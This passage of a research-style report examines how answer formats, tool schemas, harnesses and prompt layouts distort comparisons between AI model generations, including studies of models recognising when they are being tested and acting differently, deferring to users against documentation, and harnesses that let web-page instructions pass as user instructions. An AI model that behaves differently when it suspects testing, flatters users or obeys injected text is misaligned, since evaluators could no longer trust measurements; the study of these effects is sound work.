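| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% | 34.3% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and Anthropic has since released newer Sonnet and Haiku models. Choosing JSON or XML made little difference here, but three of the four models were strongly affected by whether answers were structured or free-form. Sonnet led Haiku by 0.6 points in free-form answers and by 36.2 in JSON. On easy school problems, no format had a statistically significant effect on any model.

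Fan attributes the losses to a lack of spare capacity, arguing that a model near its limits cannot reason and fill in a form at the same time. Letting Haiku reason first and convert its solution to JSON afterwards raised its accuracy from 54.3% to 82.0%, which fits this account. But Haiku and Sonnet were almost equally accurate in free-form answers, so the only evidence that Haiku had less spare capacity is the loss itself. Much of Haiku's loss came from reaching the output limit before finishing, which a higher limit could prevent. GPT-4o-mini's loss of 28 points remained even with four times the limit.

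Stronger models can lose accuracy too. On problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% when it answered in JSON, or 7 fewer correct answers out of 133. In its notes on more recent releases, Anthropic also reports changes in JSON output, on reasoning tasks in Sonnet 5.5 and with developers' own tools in Haiku 5.5.

### Defining a tool

Structured formats are hardest to avoid when a model uses tools. A tool is a function that other software runs when the model calls it. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the usual sequence: the application sends the model a request with a list of tools, the model replies with a call, the application runs the function and returns the result, and the model answers or makes another call.

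The tool `search_flights`, adapted from an example in Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, requires a destination and a departure date, and optionally accepts a number of passengers. The developer describes it in a tool schema, which gives its name, its purpose and the type of each argument. In "strict mode", the provider guarantees that the model's arguments match this schema, but providers have different rules for what the schema may contain. The table shows how the optional number of passengers works under two providers' rules.

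| | OpenAI strict mode | Anthropic strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| Is the field required? | Yes | No |
| Permitted value | Integer or null | Integer |
| Arguments if the user gives no number | `{"destination": "Tokyo", "departure_date": "2026-06-01", "passengers": null}` | `{"destination": "Tokyo", "departure_date": "2026-06-01"}` |

Both calls mean the same thing, but a scoring program that requires a word-for-word match with one reference would mark one of them wrong. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) add in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that Google's Gemini accepts only part of a common schema standard, and that the checks in vLLM, a program for running open models, depend on its settings. If a field can hold data of any kind, an evaluator may have to narrow the field's definition for all providers or write a separate definition for each.

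The rules also change between releases from one developer. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Structured outputs* listed strict mode as a trial feature available only for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. GPT-6 Astra supports tools only through OpenAI's Responses API, so evaluators have to rewrite tool tests that use the older Chat Completions interface. GPT-5.4 and later models can search for tools and load their definitions when needed. In a test that uses this feature, a newer model starts with only some of the definitions, while an older model needs all of them from the start.

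### Putting the schema into the prompt

Software then turns the schema into text, a step called serialisation. OpenAI inserts the tool definitions into the system message in a syntax it trained the model to read, and this syntax may differ between generations.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an open account of this step. The team presented tools in JSON, XML or Markdown, and had the models write calls in JSON, XML or a version of XML that states each value's type. During mid-training, the stage after general training on text, the team used all nine combinations so that the models would learn what tools do and not just one syntax. Half the calls were in XML. The released models read tool definitions in Markdown by default because it took 18.5% fewer tokens than JSON.

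The conversion introduced a bug. In an airline-reservation tool, the passenger argument referred to a definition elsewhere in the schema, but the compact text left out that definition's fields. Without them, the model sometimes wrote `date_of_birth` where the tool required `dob`. The tool rejected these calls, and the model had to try again.

The team measured the effect on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calling. BFCL scores a call by breaking it down into its grammatical parts instead of comparing raw text (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*). In one evaluation across six combinations of presentation and call format, fixing the bug raised accuracy on single-turn tasks from 74.65% to 76.98%. An evaluator who applied the fix between testing an older model and a newer one could have mistaken this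 2.3-point gain for an improvement in the model.

### How the model writes the call

Developers train models to write tool calls in particular formats, and a model may return to a familiar format even when the prompt asks for another. In *Notation Matters*, Kutschka and Geiger (2026) replaced JSON with TOON, a compact notation that uses indentation and tables in place of most brackets and quotation marks. Their pilot runs included a common layout in which the model writes its thought, its chosen action and the action's input on labelled lines. When TOON had to go inside the labelled input field, the models reverted to JSON regardless of the format instructions, though the paper doesn't report how often. The main experiment avoided this by asking for TOON without such a label, in most tests as the entire reply.

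Even then, results depended on the model. The study covered five configurations of open models with 17 to 32 billion active parameters. On one part of BFCL, Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy fell from 89% to 53% when it read tool definitions in TOON but still wrote its calls in JSON. Qwen3-32B's average accuracy over four benchmarks when reading TOON matched its JSON accuracy with thinking on, but was 8 points lower with thinking off. When the models also had to write calls in TOON or a second compact notation, most models' accuracy fell to nearly zero on tasks that needed several calls at once. The largest current models may do better.

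A model can also call tools by writing a short program. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) reports that 14 models averaged 78.6% accuracy on 309 BFCL questions with JSON calls and 77.0% with programs, a difference well within the margin of error. When the models had to make several calls at once, accuracy was lower with programs (71.4%) than with JSON (85.5%), largely because three OpenAI models encoded line breaks wrongly in their programs. An evaluator who used only programs might have concluded that these models were poor at planning several calls.

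In *Natural Language Tools* (2025), writing tool calls in ordinary language raised scores by 26.1 points for open models and 10.6 points for leading closed ones. The method also separates choosing a tool from writing the reply, so the change of syntax may account for only part of the gain.

Fan also found that forcing a function call can hurt reasoning. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the hard problems in ordinary text but only 10% when it had to submit its answer through a function call, because it filled in the function's arguments without writing out any reasoning. When Fan made the call optional, the model made one on only 8 of 100 problems and solved 57%.

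### Parsing, validation and retries

A program called a parser then has to recognise the call in the model's output. OpenAI and Anthropic do this on their own servers and return the call as structured data. With an open model, the evaluator often has to choose the parser, and vLLM has different parsers for different models. The wrong one could miss a call that the model wrote correctly.

BFCL can test models in two modes. In native mode, the server converts the tool definitions and parses the calls. In prompt mode, the benchmark puts the definitions in the prompt as text and looks for calls in the model's reply. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports the better of the two results for models that support both modes, and the prompt-mode result for the rest. This favours models that support both, though the comparison may be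 fair for a user who can choose the mode.

After parsing, the software validates the arguments against the schema. Without strict mode, Claude might give the number of passengers as the text "two" instead of the number 2, and the booking system would fail. In strict mode, the software lets the model choose only tokens that keep the arguments valid. The model can still enter the wrong date in the right format. If an evaluator used strict mode for a newer model but not for an older one, the setting could explain a fall in invalid calls.

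The harness decides what happens when a call fails. It may record an error, repair the call or ask the model to try again, and retries can hide much of the difference between two models. If each attempt is valid with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a valid call within r retries is

1 − (1 − p)^(r+1)

If an older model writes a valid tool call 80% of the time and a newer one 95%, the gap is 15 points without retries. Allowing one retry raises the rates to 96% and 99.75% and narrows the gap to 3.75 points.

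TOON is more compact than JSON, but in Kutschka and Geiger's experiment, Qwen3-32B with thinking on used 8% more tokens when it also had to write calls in TOON, because it reasoned again after each failed call.

In a test of harmful behaviour, a failed tool call can look like restraint. If an older and a newer model both try to send a damaging email in 40% of runs in one context and 10% in another, each has a behavioural separation of 30 points. But if a quarter of the older model's calls are invalid and the harness records only emails sent, its measured rates fall to 30% and 7.5%, and its separation falls to 22.5 points. The newer model, with no invalid calls, would appear more context-dependent even though both models try equally often. Recording attempted calls as well as completed ones would prevent this error.

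A model can score better on tool tests because its output fits the interface better. Chen, Chen and Kong (2026), in *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, studied prompts that add written "skills" to a model's instructions. They converted answers to a standard form and rescored them, and also tested prompts that changed only the format. They concluded that a better fit with the interface explained several apparent gains on BFCL.

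### BFCL's format-sensitivity test

The Berkeley team added a test of format sensitivity to version 4 of BFCL. The team announced it on its project page, Gorilla, in July 2025, along with tests of web search and memory. The leaderboard reports format sensitivity separately and does not count it towards the overall score. Two models can therefore have the same overall score even if one does well only in certain formats.

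Other versions of the benchmark may leave out the format sensitivity test. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, part of a separate evaluation package, includes format sensitivity in its description of the benchmark, but none of the 22 question groups it lists is for that test. Running this version therefore gives no separate measure of how much the format matters.

*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports that tools raised accuracy on questions a program can answer, but made comparisons between pairs of models more sensitive to prompt wording than when the models reasoned without tools. It recommends reporting how often each model calls its tools and how stable the comparison is across several wordings.

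### The harness

The harness also determines how a model sees its earlier calls and their results. According to Zhu and colleagues, one harness may keep tool results and errors in separate fields, while another merges them into the chat history. If merging puts a web page's text into a user message, the model may give instructions on that page the same authority as instructions from the user. Developers also train models for particular harnesses. The K2-Horizon team found that its largest model had trouble with unfamiliar harness formats, and gave it extra training on examples.

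Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, ran Gemini 3.5 Flash in two coding harnesses, Google's own Gemini CLI and OpenCode, which can run models from many developers. In part of the test, the user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. The model went along without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies in Gemini CLI and in all six in OpenCode. If an evaluator had tested an older model in Gemini CLI and a newer one in OpenCode, this difference could have looked like a change between generations.

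The sample is very small, with six replies per harness from two scenarios run three times each. The model went along in all but three of the twelve replies, and those three were all in Gemini CLI. If the harness had no effect and the replies were independent, all three would fall in the same harness about 18% of the time.

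## Prompt format as a cue about the situation

Lettered answer options, XML tags and tool definitions organise a request, but they can also suggest where it came from. For example, a prompt might list four lettered options above the instruction "Reply with one letter". The options are also a contextual cue, because they are common in exams and benchmarks but rare in messages from ordinary users. A model may infer from them that it is being tested, even if the prompt's author didn't mean to convey this.

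A cue changes behaviour only if the model picks it up and acts differently as a result. Suppose a model shows a behaviour at rate r when it treats a prompt as real use and at rate t when it treats the prompt as a test. Let q be the share of prompts in a context that it treats as real. Its overall rate in that context is qr + (1 − q)t, so the behavioural separation between contexts A and B is

separation = [q(A) − q(B)] × (r − t)

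The first factor depends on how clearly the prompts convey the two situations to this model, and the second on how differently the model acts in them.

In an invented example, an older and a newer model both show a behaviour 40% of the time when they classify a prompt as real use and 10% of the time when they classify it as a test. An evaluator writes two sets of multiple-choice prompts, one stating that the model is in a live deployment and the other that it is in a test. The older model ignores the format and relies only on the statement, so its separation is 30 points. The newer model treats lettered options as a sign of a test and classifies only 20% of the deployment prompts as real use, so its separation is 6 points. The newer model would seem much less context-dependent, although both models have the same underlying rates of 40% and 10%.

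### Three ways a fixed prompt can carry new cues

How strongly a layout points to a test depends on how much more common it is in tests than in real use. For an ideal reasoner, Bayes' rule gives

odds of a test, given the layout = odds of a test beforehand × (share of tests with the layout ÷ share of real requests with the layout)

A fixed prompt can become a stronger cue for a newer model in three ways. The newer model may have been trained on the benchmark or on discussions of it. It may infer more from the same evidence, such as the lack of emails unrelated to the plot in a simulated company. Or people may have changed how they write prompts, so that a layout once common in real use now appears mainly in tests.

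Changes in how people write prompts could greatly affect how strongly a prompt's format suggests a test. Suppose 10% of all prompts are tests, and the labels "Q:" and "A:" appear in 20% of tests and 10% of real requests. A prompt with these labels then has an 18% chance of being a test. If the share among real requests falls to 1%, the chance rises to 69%. This explanation remains a conjecture because none of the studies below tests it. Testing it would require records of how people wrote prompts over several years.

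Evidence from successive releases most directly supports better inference. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real conversations and asked which were which. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The newest model did best in each closed family, with AUROC rising from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google.

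These gains could have causes other than better inference. The tests were mostly short chat questions, while the real conversations included a larger share of coding sessions, so layout alone could help a model tell them apart. Newer models may also have been trained on more text about the benchmarks. Among Anthropic's models, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest and the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, so the difference could reflect size as well as release date. Each model also judged tests it had taken itself, so the models did not read identical transcripts.

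The wording of the question also affects results. Li and colleagues found that using a fixed set of questions instead of questions chosen for each model could lower a model's AUROC by up to 0.08, which is more than OpenAI's whole gain. On two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never labelled the transcripts as tests when asked about the motive behind them, but it did so at least 89% of the time when asked about their origin.

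Models' stated reasons for suspecting a test also change with size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, sorted these reasons into four types: the format of the task, artificial details such as made-up websites, memory of a known benchmark, and reasoning about the purpose of the prompt. Format and artificial details made up over 90% of the reasons in models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, but only about 60% in models with around 12 billion. Memory and reasoning about purpose made up about 35% in the larger models. The models came from three families and had at most 14 billion parameters. A model's stated reason also may not be what produced its answer.

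### Frozen prompts in training data

When researchers reuse a public prompt for years, a newer model's training data may include the prompt, the correct answers and papers that discuss the results, whereas an older model may have finished training before the prompt appeared. The newer model can then score higher from memory, or it can recognise the test and behave differently. Parikh warns of this risk in test prompts that stay fixed across releases and recommends running fresh scenes alongside them.

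*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that MMLU questions are widely available online, but notes that this doesn't prove models memorised them. The paper therefore tests GPT-4o on reworded versions of 100 questions. If GPT-4o had relied on the original wording, its accuracy should have fallen, but it rose from 58.8% to 67.7% with paraphrases and was 59.4% with more indirect versions. With so few questions, the rise may be due to chance. The result gives no sign that GPT-4o depended on exact wording, though it could still have remembered the facts.

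### The tag-question study

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) has the cleanest measurement of a cue whose effect changes between generations. It studies how models respond to a short tag at the end of a sentence, which is a change in wording rather than layout. The first version, from July 2026, covered 45 models, and the October version covers 106.

The study uses 20 decisions between two defensible options, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. The neutral prompt asks "Is Luna the better choice?" The tagged prompt is "Luna is the better choice, right?" The tag adds no instruction and no information about cats, but it shows which answer the user wants. Each prompt ends with a request to reply only yes or no, and each model answers it four times. Parikh asked about both options in every pair, so a model's own preference for one name cancels out. The tag effect is

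tag effect = rate of agreement with "right?" − rate of agreement with the neutral question

This is a behavioural separation, with the tagged and neutral prompts as the two contexts. The table shows examples in percentage points.

| Family | Older release | Intermediate release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3.5 Turbo: +4 | 4.1: −16 | 6.1 Sol: −28 |
| Claude | 3 Haiku: +7 | Opus 4.1: −12 | Sonnet 5.5: −39 |
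| Gemini | 2.5 Pro: +4 | 3.1 Pro: −22 | 3.8 Flash: −9 |
| Grok | 4.20: +5 | 4.3: +11 | 4.7: −3 |
| Qwen | 2.5-72B: +16 | 3-235B: −11 | 3.8-2.4T: −5 |
| DeepSeek | R1: 0 | V3.2: +21 | V4 Pro: +4 |

Older models tended to agree more when the user added "right?", while newer ones tended to agree less. The effect went from positive to negative in every family except DeepSeek, five of the six. Most of the older models' effects are too small to distinguish from zero individually, and the decline is uneven: GPT-5's effect is −8, less negative than that of the older GPT-4.1.

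The tag effect nevertheless tends to fall with later releases in a family. Parikh ranked the models in each family by release and by tag effect, then averaged the correlations between the two rankings across families. The average was −0.50 over 59 models in the six families, where −1 would mean that the effect fell with every release and 0 would mean no consistent trend. A correlation this strong would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

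However, the trend depends on how the neutral question is worded. Parikh repeated the study with two other wordings. One lists both names before asking which is better, and the other asks "Should I go with Luna?" Parikh changed the tagged prompts to match.

| Neutral question | Agreement when neutral | Agreement with "right?" | Average tag effect | Correlation with release order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
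| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | −7.1 | −0.50 |
| The same, with both names listed first | 31% | 29% | −1.4 | −0.32 |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | −17.0 | −0.11 |

When both names are listed, the correlation weakens to −0.13 after Parikh excludes models that almost never agreed with the neutral question, since their agreement had no room to fall. With the question "Should I go with Luna?", both old and new models tend to resist the tag, with no clear trend.

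For Claude Haiku 4.5, the size of the tag's effect depended heavily on how often the model agreed without it. The tag lowered agreement from 24% to 4% with the first wording, from 2% to 0% with both names listed, and from 59% to 8% with "Should I go with Luna?" The change between generations also depends on the wording. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-6.1 Sol, the tag effect fell by 32 points with the first wording, 48 with both names listed, and 21 with "Should I go with Luna?"

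Part of the older models' agreement was a bias toward the word "yes". To test for this, Parikh had models answer A or B instead of yes or no, and varied which letter meant yes. The tag effect fell from +16 to 0 for Qwen2.5-72B and from +24 to +6 for Microsoft's Phi-4. The newer models' resistance persisted with letters. Of the 49 models with a clearly negative effect, 48 stayed negative. The correlation with release order weakened from −0.50 to −0.37, so the labels explain only part of the trend.

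The newer models still took the user's preference into account. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Replacing "right?" with "correct?" gave nearly the same results. The models therefore seem to respond to the construction of the sentence, and an evaluator who measured deference to users with the "right?" tag alone could wrongly conclude that newer models had overcome it. The problem is worse if developers have trained models on sentences of this kind, because a fixed test would then measure only the form that training had corrected.

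Parikh can't say why the change happened. Newer models are usually more capable, so the study can't separate the effect of release date from that of capability. Parikh also gave most of the later models a larger output limit. None of the checkpoints Parikh tested from four open training pipelines developed resistance to the tag at any stage, so the cause may be a training step that those pipelines lack.

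A tag question shows what a user wants to hear, but not whether the user is real. However, Parikh suggests that a recent model might take being required to answer yes or no on a matter of taste as a sign that it is being tested. If so, the reply format would be a cue in every condition of the study.

### Real requests that look like tests

Many studies of test recognition examine a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model reads a prompt. Researchers train a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations, to distinguish test prompts from prompts in real use. If the probe succeeds, the activations differ between the two kinds of prompt. But benchmark questions, unlike real requests, usually have a rigid layout, so the probe may have learned only to recognise the layout.

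*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, March 2026) separated these two explanations with a 2×2 design that combined two contexts with two formats.

| | Test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Conversational format | First lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning benchmark | User requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

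The experiment had five steps:

1. Devbunova selected 1,076 benchmark questions and the same number of user requests with similar lengths, so that a probe could not rely on length.
2. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote suitable user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, without mentioning a test.
3. Llama-3.1-8B read all the prompts, and Devbunova recorded its activations at the last token of each.
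4. A standard probe learned from benchmark questions and conversational user requests only. In this training data, format and context always went together.
5. A second probe learned from all four sets, where format no longer gave away the context.

The table shows how often each probe labelled a prompt as a test.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
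| Tests in conversational format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests in conversational format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to recognise format. It labelled 94.5% of real requests as tests once they were rewritten to look like benchmark questions, and it missed every test in conversational format. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the rigid template rather than the formal language. Some of the first rewrites accidentally included answers. When those answers were included, the probe labelled only 55% to 70% of the rewritten multiple-choice requests as tests, so leaked answers can't explain the result.

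The second probe's success shows that the activations contain enough information to sort the four sets correctly, but it is weaker evidence that they represent testing itself. Nothing in a line of MuTual dialogue marks it as a test, so the probe may have learned to tell MuTual's dialogues from ShareGPT's requests. It could also have picked up DeepSeek-V3's writing style, which appears only in the rewritten real requests. The study used only linear probes on one small model. The researchers did not ask Llama whether it was in a test, so the 94.5% error rate applies only to the probe.

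### Asking the models directly

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether 37 configurations of open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, could recognise tests. On 500 chat transcripts from an earlier study by Needham and colleagues, 24 of the 37 did so better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. The researchers then used Devbunova's four sets of prompts. The table gives AUROC for four models with published results on both the transcripts and the prompts.

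| Model | Chat transcripts | Format and context separated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.676 | 0.508 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 0.675 | 0.459 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 0.667 | 0.541 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.644 | 0.491 |

All four fell to near chance. Gemma and Llama correctly labelled over 90% of tests in benchmark format, but almost none of the real requests in that format. For these models, the layout worked as a cue that changed their answers as well as what a probe could detect.

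These scores probably understate recognition, however, because the comparison reuses Devbunova's substitute data. A model that reasonably takes a stray line of dialogue for ordinary conversation is scored as wrong. The highest score on these prompts, 0.622, came from a model with only 1 billion parameters.

Nayan and colleagues also found that probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 when rewritten prompts made models' own answers much less accurate. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy, for example, fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. They conclude that models still recognize tests internally. But several of these rewrites added the same text to every prompt, such as a request for JSON or a statement that the model was undergoing testing, so the original differences in layout between tests and real requests remained. A probe could still have relied on them.

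### Does recognition grow with model size?

Much of the concern that models recognize tests comes from two 2025 papers. Needham and colleagues asked leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to Li and colleagues, the highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents. These results show that strong models can often tell tests from real use when asked. They don't show how much the models relied on format, though Nayan and colleagues' results on the same chat transcripts suggest that smaller models relied on it heavily. None of these studies tested the leading closed models on a version of the task that separated format from context.

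The claim about size comes from Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*. They applied probes to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that AUROC rose with size along a power law, which they proposed to extrapolate to future models. Later papers, including *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), still repeat the claim.

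Chaudhary and colleagues did not separate format from context, so larger models might simply represent layout more distinctly. Three of their four model families had only one or two sizes, and they left Qwen out of the main analysis because its results were anomalous and its developers might have trained it on benchmarks. They also scored each model by its best layer, which gives larger models more chances of a high score because they usually have more layers. When they ran gpt-oss-20b with three chat templates, the default scored substantially higher than the other two, so a change of template can look like a change in recognition.

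Results from more closely spaced model sizes do not fit a single curve. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used a similar probe on the same 400 test and deployment prompts. The table shows each model's best AUROC.

| Family | Results from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 0.711; 1.5B: 0.791; 3B: 0.792; 7B: 0.690; 14B: 0.754; 32B: 0.730 |
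| Gemma 2 | 2B: 0.756; 9B: 0.660; 27B: 0.586 |

As model size increases, Qwen2.5 improves and then gets worse, while Gemma 2 gets steadily worse. When Manek asked the Gemma models directly, their accuracy also fell with size, from 77.0% to 50.7%.

Manek checked whether Qwen had memorised the prompts. Given the first 60% of a prompt, none of the models reproduced much of the rest, and the prompts were harder for all of them to predict than similar text from the same source. This makes simple memorisation unlikely, but the models may still have read general discussions of AI evaluation. Manek didn't control for format either, so although the study is evidence against a universal law of size, it doesn't show what the probes detect.

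Nayan and colleagues found a weak relationship between model size and AUROC on the chat transcripts, with AUROC rising by about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, had a larger effect, raising AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. Successive generations often differ in this training as well as in size, so even a reliable size trend would be a poor guide to what changes between them.

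Some more direct evidence links benchmark prompts to the idea of testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes probes trained on 16 pairs of prompts that named the other party as either a real user or an AI evaluator. Although the probes were not trained on benchmark layouts, they separated real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six open models. This is consistent with benchmark prompts suggesting a test to the model. However, when the researchers had another model read the answers to the honesty questions, it found that at least 93.9% of the answers showed no sign of suspecting a test.

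### From recognition to behaviour

A model that is better at recognizing tests does not necessarily behave more differently in tests than in real use. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 12.2% of those described as a real situation and 13.2% of those that mentioned a grader. Both framings lowered compliance by about 5 or 6 percentage points, and they differed from each other by only 1 point. An evaluator who compared only the graded and plain versions would have attributed the drop to testing, even though describing the situation as real produced a similar drop.

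The models that recognised tests best on the chat transcripts were also the least affected by these framings. The rank correlation was −0.79, and a correlation remained after the researchers accounted for model size. In the formula for separation, the difference in q can be larger while the difference between r and t is smaller. A newer generation could therefore recognise tests more often than its predecessor and still show less context-dependence.

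## Whether newer models are less sensitive to format

Many of the largest format effects on record come from models that developers have since replaced, such as the GPT-4 version that mostly failed to write programs when the prompt was in JSON. This suggests an optimistic argument:

1. Each generation of models is less sensitive to format than the one before.
2. Comparisons between generations go wrong only because models are sensitive to format.
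3. The problem is therefore fading, even if evaluators change nothing.

### One gamble, asked in many ways

The best evidence that sensitivity is falling comes from *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It measured how willing models are to take risks and whether this changes when the same question is put differently. The model chooses between a sure payment and a gamble with equal chances of paying 20 tokens or nothing. (Tokens here are points in a game, not units of text.) The sure payment ranges from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one, and the model faces each of the 11 choices 50 times.

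A model's certainty equivalent is the sure payment at which it would choose the gamble half the time, estimated by fitting a curve to its answers. The gamble pays 10 tokens on average, so a model with a certainty equivalent of 7 gives up 3 tokens of expected payment to avoid the risk. A risk-neutral model that gambles when offered 9 tokens and takes the sure payment when offered 10 scores about 9.5 rather than 10, because the curve crosses 50% midway between those offers.

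The researchers varied four things without changing the gamble: the answer format (multiple choice, JSON or free text), which option came first, whether the 11 payments appeared together or in separate prompts, and whether the model explained its reasoning before answering. For each, they reported the largest difference between certainty equivalents. If a model's certainty equivalent is 8 tokens when the gamble comes first and 9 when the sure payment comes first, the difference for option order is 1 token.

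The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 at up to three sizes. The differences mostly shrank from one generation to the next, and larger models were more stable in every generation. The two smaller sizes broke the trend at GPT-5.4, which they can't explain. The models also moved towards risk neutrality. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

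Four recent models also received 37 rewritten versions of the prompt and 31 versions with an added sentence. The table gives the results in game tokens, and larger numbers mean less stability. The first row shows the standard deviation when the prompt stays the same, and the other rows show the largest differences.

| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
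| Nothing (same prompt repeated) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Prompt rewritten | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Sentence added | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payments together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

Results for three of the models hardly changed with format. Opus 5 is the least stable in every row, although one sentence in the paper calls it the most stable.

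The zeros may slightly overstate how steady the other models are. The rows for rewritten prompts and added sentences exclude the least steady 20% of versions, about seven rewritten prompts and six sentences. The one-token steps can also hide small shifts, since a model whose true switching point moved from 9.2 to 9.8 would still make the same 11 choices. These four models used their default reasoning settings, whereas the five GPT generations ran without built-in reasoning, so the two sets of results don't form a single series.

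### Stability on questions with a calculable answer

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are more stable because they calculate the expected value of each option, which gives the same result however the question is asked. As evidence, early GPT models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the payments together or reasoned before answering, both of which make the calculation easier.

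This explanation limits how far the trend is likely to extend. The study also included realistic scenarios, in which models often avoided risk. In some, the bad outcome was just a smaller quantity, such as less revenue, and the prompt didn't make clear whether to maximise that quantity or be careful. Changes to the prompt in these scenarios moved the certainty equivalent by 15% to 24% of the range of payoffs. The shift was 1% to 6% in scenarios where the bad outcome had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. Models were stable when the scenario pointed to a single rule, whether or not that rule was to maximise expected value. Many behaviours that evaluators compare, such as refusing a borderline request, have no such rule.

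Refusals also provide the clearest counterexample to a steady decline in format sensitivity. One task offers the model a choice between a fixed level of autonomy and a gamble on a higher or lower level. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of calls on this task when the gamble came first and 1% when the fixed level came first. Its predecessor, Opus 5, refused none of its 17,750 calls across all tasks. An evaluator would therefore report that refusals on this task rose by either 89 percentage points or 1 between these generations, depending on the order of the options. The safety filter returns no reason for a refusal, so the cause is unknown.

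### Steady totals on a law school test

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on the American law school admission test. One prompt contained little more than the question. Another told the model to act as an expert instructor and follow a set method, and a third told it to reply with a single letter. The table shows accuracy on 1,037 questions for two leading models of 2025 and two small ones.

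| Model | Question only | Expert method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |

None of the eight models showed a significant difference between prompts. But GPT-5 missed only about 12 questions with the simplest prompt, so no other prompt could have raised its score by more than 1.2 points. The questions are also easy for GPT-5, so a prompt that slightly weakened its reasoning might not have lowered its score. A harder test could still show differences between prompts.

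The small models' totals had plenty of room to rise or fall and were steady too, but their individual answers were not. When Ku shuffled the answer options, the 7B model got 150 questions right only in the original order and 158 only in the shuffled order. About 30% of its answers switched between right and wrong, but its total rose by less than a point. Much of this switching may be chance, since when the model was asked the same question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 35% of cases.

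Differences in scores between prompts can also arise by chance. On a separate test of 77 questions, the 8B model scored 53% with the question-only prompt and 70% with the letter-only prompt, a statistically significant difference that disappeared on the 1,037 questions. Ku's results suggest that reasoning models are not very sensitive to prompts on the larger test, but the study does not compare successive generations, so it doesn't show whether newer models are less sensitive.

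Changing the template can improve results on some examples and worsen them on others, and these effects can cancel in an average even without random variation. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four models with several templates per task and found that a single template was rarely the best or worst for every example. The combination of template and example accounted for 54% of the variability in results on individual examples. This is acceptable when comparing total scores, but it is a problem for evaluators who want to know which questions a new model gets wrong.

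### Sensitivity that comes from scoring

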